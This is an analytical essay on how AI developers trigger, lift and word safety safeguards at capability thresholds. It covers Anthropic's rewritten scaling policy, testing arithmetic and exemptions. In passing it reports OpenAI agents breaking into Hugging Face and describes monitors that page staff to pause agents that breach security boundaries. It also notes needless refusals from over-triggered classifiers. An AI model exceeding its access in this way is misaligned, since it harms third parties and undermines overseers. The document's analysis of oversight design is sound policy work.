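Pressure can bias an assessment even if nobody lies. Assessors decide which experts to consult, how to word a survey and whether to run one more test, and each decision can lean slightly toward the convenient result. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 was one-sided, but an honest assessor could have made the same choice, so outsiders find it difficult to detect the effect of the pressure.

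A company will sometimes voice its concerns even when doing so has serious consequences for it. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra in August 2026 and paused work as a result. However, the pause was partial, and OpenAI probably had more to lose from a miss than before because its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. In the table's terms, the company was already bearing more than a tenth of the harm.

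### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Karnofsky, the old list of thresholds and required safeguards was meant to serve three purposes: to recommend what the whole industry should do, to give Anthropic a framework for assessing risk in public, and to push the company to build safeguards quickly. The new policy handles these purposes separately.

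The most demanding measures in Anthropic's policy are now recommendations to the industry. One is that developers at certain thresholds make a strong argument that their work will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Another is security that could protect weights against state-level thieves. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not match them, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards and adds more if other companies do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

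Anthropic's commitment to ASL-3 protections for the weapons thresholds still applies whatever competitors do. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that those safeguards work better and it can match them at a similar cost.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable, to keep up the pressure on itself. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report them. Anthropic does not treat the goals as binding, but says it will openly grade its progress. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will still motivate people. He compares the change to a five-kilometre race, in which a runner trying for a personal record will finish faster than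 one trying for the world record.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it estimates the overall risk from its models and explains why it went ahead. The estimate includes models that only its staff use if those pose significantly more risk than the public ones. If Anthropic proceeds partly because competitors pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. The policy requires independent outside review only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

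These changes make it much easier to admit that a model has reached a higher threshold, because that conclusion used to imply a pause and now mainly implies an explanation. Karnofsky expects people to find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports when particular conclusions do not bring "excessive/unreasonable self-imposed consequences". The changes also make the higher thresholds resemble labels, since reaching one requires much less action than before.

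### Whether the rewrite mended the trigger

Critics object that Anthropic protected its assessments by dropping the promise to pause, which had made them matter. Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They say breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending the release would cause the same alarm. They were less worried than some other critics because they had never thought a pause was likely and the old policy already contained the escape clause.

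Anthropic replies that it could not have kept the promise in a useful way. It says that one company might not be able to achieve the robust protections in the old policy, and that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but this would have gone against the intent of the policy. Karnofsky adds that rivals not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

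Anthropic could instead have kept the promise until it became impossible, and then openly used the escape clause. The old policy would then have required it to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Karnofsky doubts that this would have caused much alarm, because the evidence of danger would still have been ambiguous. Other companies would have learned that they could drop safety commitments once these became inconvenient, without anyone minding. But critics can say that those companies learned much the same from the rewrite, only earlier. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar policies and worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adopting the new reports.

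Many people had also relied on the old promise. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, writes that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. They dismissed his warnings that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He regards the rewrite as a meaningful breach of a promise, even though the text always allowed revisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing. But he argues that people should judge a revision on its merits, because companies that cannot correct a bad commitment will avoid making commitments.

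Habryka's objection matters for future triggers. A promise to act at a threshold deters a company from ignoring the threshold only if breaking the promise would harm the company, and each easy revision makes the next one easier. However, Karnofsky says that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and that it took a year of effort.

Self-interest can also influence a Risk Report. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund describe as grading its own homework. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good, and he relies on outsiders to compare different companies' reports. He says Anthropic required outside review only at a late stage because the company had almost no experience with such review and few reviewers were free of conflicts of interest.

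Early experience partly supports him. METR's review of the August 2026 report gave readers a second opinion on a borderline judgment, which they might not have had if that judgment could have led to a pause. But METR could give that opinion only because Anthropic chose to show it the figures.

The ordinary safeguards have survived too. Four months after the rewrite, Anthropic released Fable 5 with its strict biology classifiers. That fits the table, in which a company acts readily when a trigger requires only classifiers. The old promise was meant for dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic may now go ahead with such a model if it explains why.

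Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have kept more of the old policy's force without promising to pause. It could have required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, or committed to minimum staffing or spending on the goals in its roadmap. Such measures are much less burdensome than a pause, so they would give assessors less reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, but would still require the company to act when one had. Despite these reservations, their rather negative first reaction to the rewritten policy became more positive as they studied it. They concluded that honesty about the company's limits was better than a commitment it would not have followed.

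## Reducing unnecessary activations while keeping misses rare

With the weaker test in the worked example, a developer puts safeguards on 50 harmless models in every batch of 100. Raising the cut-off would spare some of them, but the developer would also clear more of the dangerous ones. Most other ways to reduce unnecessary safeguards cost money or let through a few additional dangerous models.

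### A follow-up test

In two-stage testing, a sensitive screen switches on provisional safeguards, and the developer then uses a slower, more specific test to decide whether to keep them. The trigger in the worked example can serve as the screen. Suppose the follow-up test confirms 95 percent of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly confirms 20 percent of the harmless ones.

| In a batch of 100 models, 20 of them dangerous | Dangerous models with safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards | Dangerous models missed |
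|---|---|---|---|
| After the screen | 19.3 | 50 | 0.7 |
| After the follow-up test | 18.4 | 10 | 1.6 |

Needless activations fall by 40 and misses rise by just under one. If a needless activation does one unit of harm and a miss does 20, the developer avoids 40 units and adds 19, for a net gain of 21. The 69 follow-up tests are therefore worth running only if the average burden per test is at most 0.3 units. Delay also reduces the gain. If the test takes a quarter of the time that a model stays on the market, the 40 harmless models keep their safeguards for that quarter, which adds back 10 units of harm.

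The developer lifts safeguards from about 42 harmless models for every dangerous one, so a model cleared by the follow-up test still has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless activation, lifting safeguards is justified when that chance is below 4.8 percent, as it is here. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the cut-off would be 1 percent, and the developer should leave the safeguards on or find a better test.

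A good follow-up test also makes a more sensitive screen practical. If the screen caught 99 percent of dangerous models, it would flag 13 or 14 more harmless ones, but only about three of those would keep their safeguards, and final misses would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. Final misses could not fall below one however sensitive the screen was, because the follow-up test would still clear one in 20 dangerous models.

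These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If harmless models did well on the screen because they had seen the answers, and the follow-up used similar questions, the developer would wrongly confirm far more than 20 percent of them. The follow-up should therefore be a different kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biosafety threshold. The Forum also points out that better information may not be enough for an attacker who lacks a laboratory or the materials. A screen could test knowledge, and a follow-up could test whether people with the model's help can do the practical work. The trial with 153 novices was a test of this kind, and it took about eight months to report.

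METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies that trail the leading AI developers, puts the follow-up test earlier. The screen uses cheap benchmarks with pass marks set well below the scores of human experts. A model that reaches any pass mark goes on to intensive evaluation, and an outside organisation helps decide which dangerous abilities the company can rule out. If the company cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts further frontier development until it can. When a developer does all this before release, the provisional safeguards never affect customers, and a false positive mostly causes delay.

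OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-stage check on individual activities. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, though the share varies a good deal.

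A second check is much easier to afford on requests than on whole models. The classifier in the earlier example flagged about 10,000 of 10 million requests, or 0.1 percent. A second check that cost 100 times as much per request would add only 10 percent to the total cost of checking. If it upheld 95 percent of the correct blocks and 10 percent of the wrong ones, about 90 correct blocks and 1,000 wrong ones would remain. In October 2024, Anthropic was already considering such a system, in which a small model would scan answers and a stronger one would check anything suspicious.

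### Rules for lifting a safeguard

A follow-up test reduces needless activations only if the developer acts on the result, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly left the question open. A removal rule would state, when safeguards are activated, what evidence would justify lifting them, who would judge it and by when. Current policies cover these points unevenly.

Anthropic set no date for deciding whether Claude Opus 4 needed its ASL-3 protections. Under its July 2026 policy, the company will "maintain or improve" those protections at its weapons thresholds. It may change the details but must publish the changes in its Risk Reports. The policy has no procedure for lifting the protections from a model that turns out not to need them.

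At the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the halt can end without any change in the model's capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and may ask for more evaluation or stronger protection. The company's leadership then makes the final decision and commits to reassessing the safeguards over time.

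| Rule | What lifts the restriction | Who decides | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4 | A conclusion that the model has not passed the threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026, weapons thresholds | No procedure for lifting | The same two people approve the reports that record changes | None |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Adequate standards for safeguards and security | Company leadership, on internal advice | None |
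| METR's template | Evidence that rules out the ability, or safeguards that match it | A company committee and an outside organisation | Four weeks, after which development halts |

Anthropic's current rule nearly eliminates the risk of lifting a safeguard by mistake, but it makes some false positives permanent. This probably matters little for Fable 5 and its successors, given Anthropic's assessment of the risk in biology. Users of older and weaker models, however, may keep getting refusals that protect nobody.

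But a developer could use a removal rule to escape the trigger without cheating. Suppose the follow-up test wrongly clears 5 percent of dangerous models, and a developer who dislikes the result may run it again. If the errors are independent and the developer stops at the first favourable result, allowing four attempts would clear about 19 percent of the dangerous models, and misses per batch would rise from 1.6 to more than four. A removal rule therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require the developer to weigh all the results together.

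A developer can also justify exceeding its own risk limits by pointing to its rivals. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one, although it had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". This is partly reasonable, because safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can switch to another model. But a rival's release is not evidence that the model is safe, and two companies with such a clause could each use the other's release to justify its own.

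The easiest way for a company to avoid activating safeguards is to rewrite its policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. They scored the written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

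Stelling and colleagues also describe California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to a million dollars each time a large developer violates its own policy. It is unclear what counts as a violation. A precise removal rule would make violations easier to prove, so the law may give companies a reason to write vague rules unless regulators ask for detail.

If a deadline passes without a decision, the better default is probably to keep the safeguards, require the developer to publish its evidence so far, and let an outside reviewer rule on it. If the safeguards lapsed instead, a developer who wanted to remove them would only have to work slowly. Keeping them without the other two requirements would keep misses rare but give the developer no reason to finish the study. A company has little reason to accept this default, because it would lose some money and control while its customers bear most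 of the burden of needless safeguards.

### Cheaper responses at lower probabilities

A developer can also match the response to the probability of the hazard. Under the cut-off formula, a response that imposes less burden when the model is harmless is worth starting at a lower probability. Once such a response is in place, a stronger one is justified only by the further harm it prevents.

All figures in the following example are invented. The unit is again the loss from needless classifiers, and monitoring means staff review suspicious conversations and close accounts.

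| Response | Cost if the model is harmless | Harm prevented if it is dangerous, after costs | Probability at which to move up to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Classifiers as well | 1 | 20 | 6% |
| Withholding the model | 10 | 24 | 69% |

Moving from monitoring to classifiers adds 0.9 units of loss and prevents another 15, so the cut-off is 0.9/15.9, or about 6 percent. Withholding the model adds 9 more units than classifiers do and prevents only 4 more, so the developer should be fairly sure the model is dangerous before withholding it. If the only options were withholding the model and doing nothing, the cut-off would be 29 percent.

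With the weaker test, a developer limited to those two choices would lose about 274 units per batch, and one with all three responses would lose about 133. Nearly all of the saving comes from the classifiers. Removing the monitoring step would add only about one unit to the loss, because a test this weak rarely pushes the probability below 6 percent for a dangerous model. Monitoring is more useful when staff can act before any harm is done, as OpenAI's teams can when they pause an agent on the company's own computers. It is much less useful against someone who gets the one answer they need before anyone looks.

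Companies already vary their responses, but mostly by how dangerous an ability is, not by how likely the model is to have it. Under OpenAI's framework, a High level in AI self-improvement requires only better security, a High level in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse, and a Critical level halts development. The framework leaves open what to do about a model with, say, a 30 percent chance of being Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI had to improvise a response for Astra, letting paused work resume as each project met the stricter controls, with safety research first.

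Anthropic's policies also show signs of graded responses to doubt. A footnote in its May 2025 policy allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training of a model just below a threshold. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with milder requirements.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) goes further and proposes replacing loosely worded thresholds with a standard list of precursor abilities, the components from which a dangerous ability develops. Precursors are easier to test for and appear sooner, so a developer who acts on them should have fewer misses. But the developer will also act on many models that never acquire the full ability, so the response to a precursor should impose little burden. A fixed list also won't catch a model that becomes dangerous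 by a route nobody listed.

### Exempting verified experts

Exemptions reduce the harm from false positives without changing the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants for exemptions by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Its 2025 policy required it to show that vetting, monitoring, secure access and stored logs gave the same assurance for these users as the ordinary safeguards. The current policy keeps the exemptions but does not state how many users hold them or how often Anthropic has withdrawn one. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the assurance is the same.

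Suppose that verified experts would receive 5,000 of the 10,000 wrong blocks in the earlier example, and that two of the 100 malicious requests come from verified accounts. Exempting those accounts would halve the wrong blocks and lose about 1.9 correct ones. The exemption does more good than harm unless a correct block prevents more than about 2,600 times the harm that a wrong block causes. If a wrong block does $10 of harm, that threshold is $26,000 of expected harm, which a correct block would prevent if it lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar attack by one in 38 million. The exemption is easy to justify for common cybercrime, but for pandemics it depends on how many malicious users pass the vetting. Vetting that admitted a tenth as many would raise the threshold from 2,600 times to 26,000 times.

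Vetting makes the same two errors as any other test. It turns away honest people without institutional backing, and it admits some people it should not. It also gives people a reason to steal verified accounts.

The exemption fits some thresholds better than others. Anthropic's basic weapons threshold is about people with an undergraduate's knowledge, so exempting an established virologist gives up little protection. Its threshold for novel weapons is about well-funded teams, and its example is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. Such a team would look much like a legitimate applicant, so exemptions at that threshold should probably cover particular projects and not whole organisations. That means more paperwork for the scientists who already lose most from the classifiers.

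Exemptions also lower the cut-off for activating safeguards. If they halved the harm from a needless activation, the cut-off would fall from 4.8 to 2.4 percent. That is almost exactly the chance of danger that remains after a model passes the follow-up test, so the developer would gain almost nothing by lifting the safeguards. A company that improves its exemptions therefore has less need for the follow-up test.

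### Wording that separates precaution from finding

A developer that activates safeguards while still uncertain can avoid misleading people about what it knows. It could state separately whether it is treating the capability threshold as reached and whether it has found that the model reached it, and give a probability and its reasons. This does not change the number of unnecessary activations, but it makes readers less likely to mistake a precaution for a finding and feel deceived if the model proves harmless.

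Under METR's template, a company publishes early-warning scores, below which it is confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the scores it would expect from a model that has the ability. The company treats a model that scores between the two as dangerous without labelling it dangerous, and anyone can see where the model falls.

Press reports do not reliably distinguish models that may meet a capability threshold from models confirmed to meet it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The next day, eWeek ran the headline *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the finding two weeks later, but no one had established it when the headline appeared. A Bloomberg report by Coulton (2025) was more careful the previous December, with the headline "Planning as Though New AI Models Can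 Pose 'High' Risk". Two headlines cannot show how often reporters get this right.

OpenAI's own wording made the mistake easier. In the same post, it wrote that it had "determined" that Astra models "may have" a critical level of ability, which sounds both certain and doubtful. "Planning as though" is harder to misread, because a shortened headline would still mention planning. A company could help by using a short, fixed term for each status, such as "precautionary" and "confirmed", in the title of the announcement.

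Readers would learn much more from a probability than from "may" or "cannot rule out", which could mean 5 percent or 60. But companies have reasons not to publish one. A stated 30 percent chance that a product could help someone build a weapon would draw attention from lawyers, and anyone could use it to work out how the company weighs a miss against a needless activation. The people choosing the number would also be tempted to understate it. Nobody could detect this by checking how often such estimates came true, because developers have resolved too few activations. The reasons and test scores published with the number would be easier to check.
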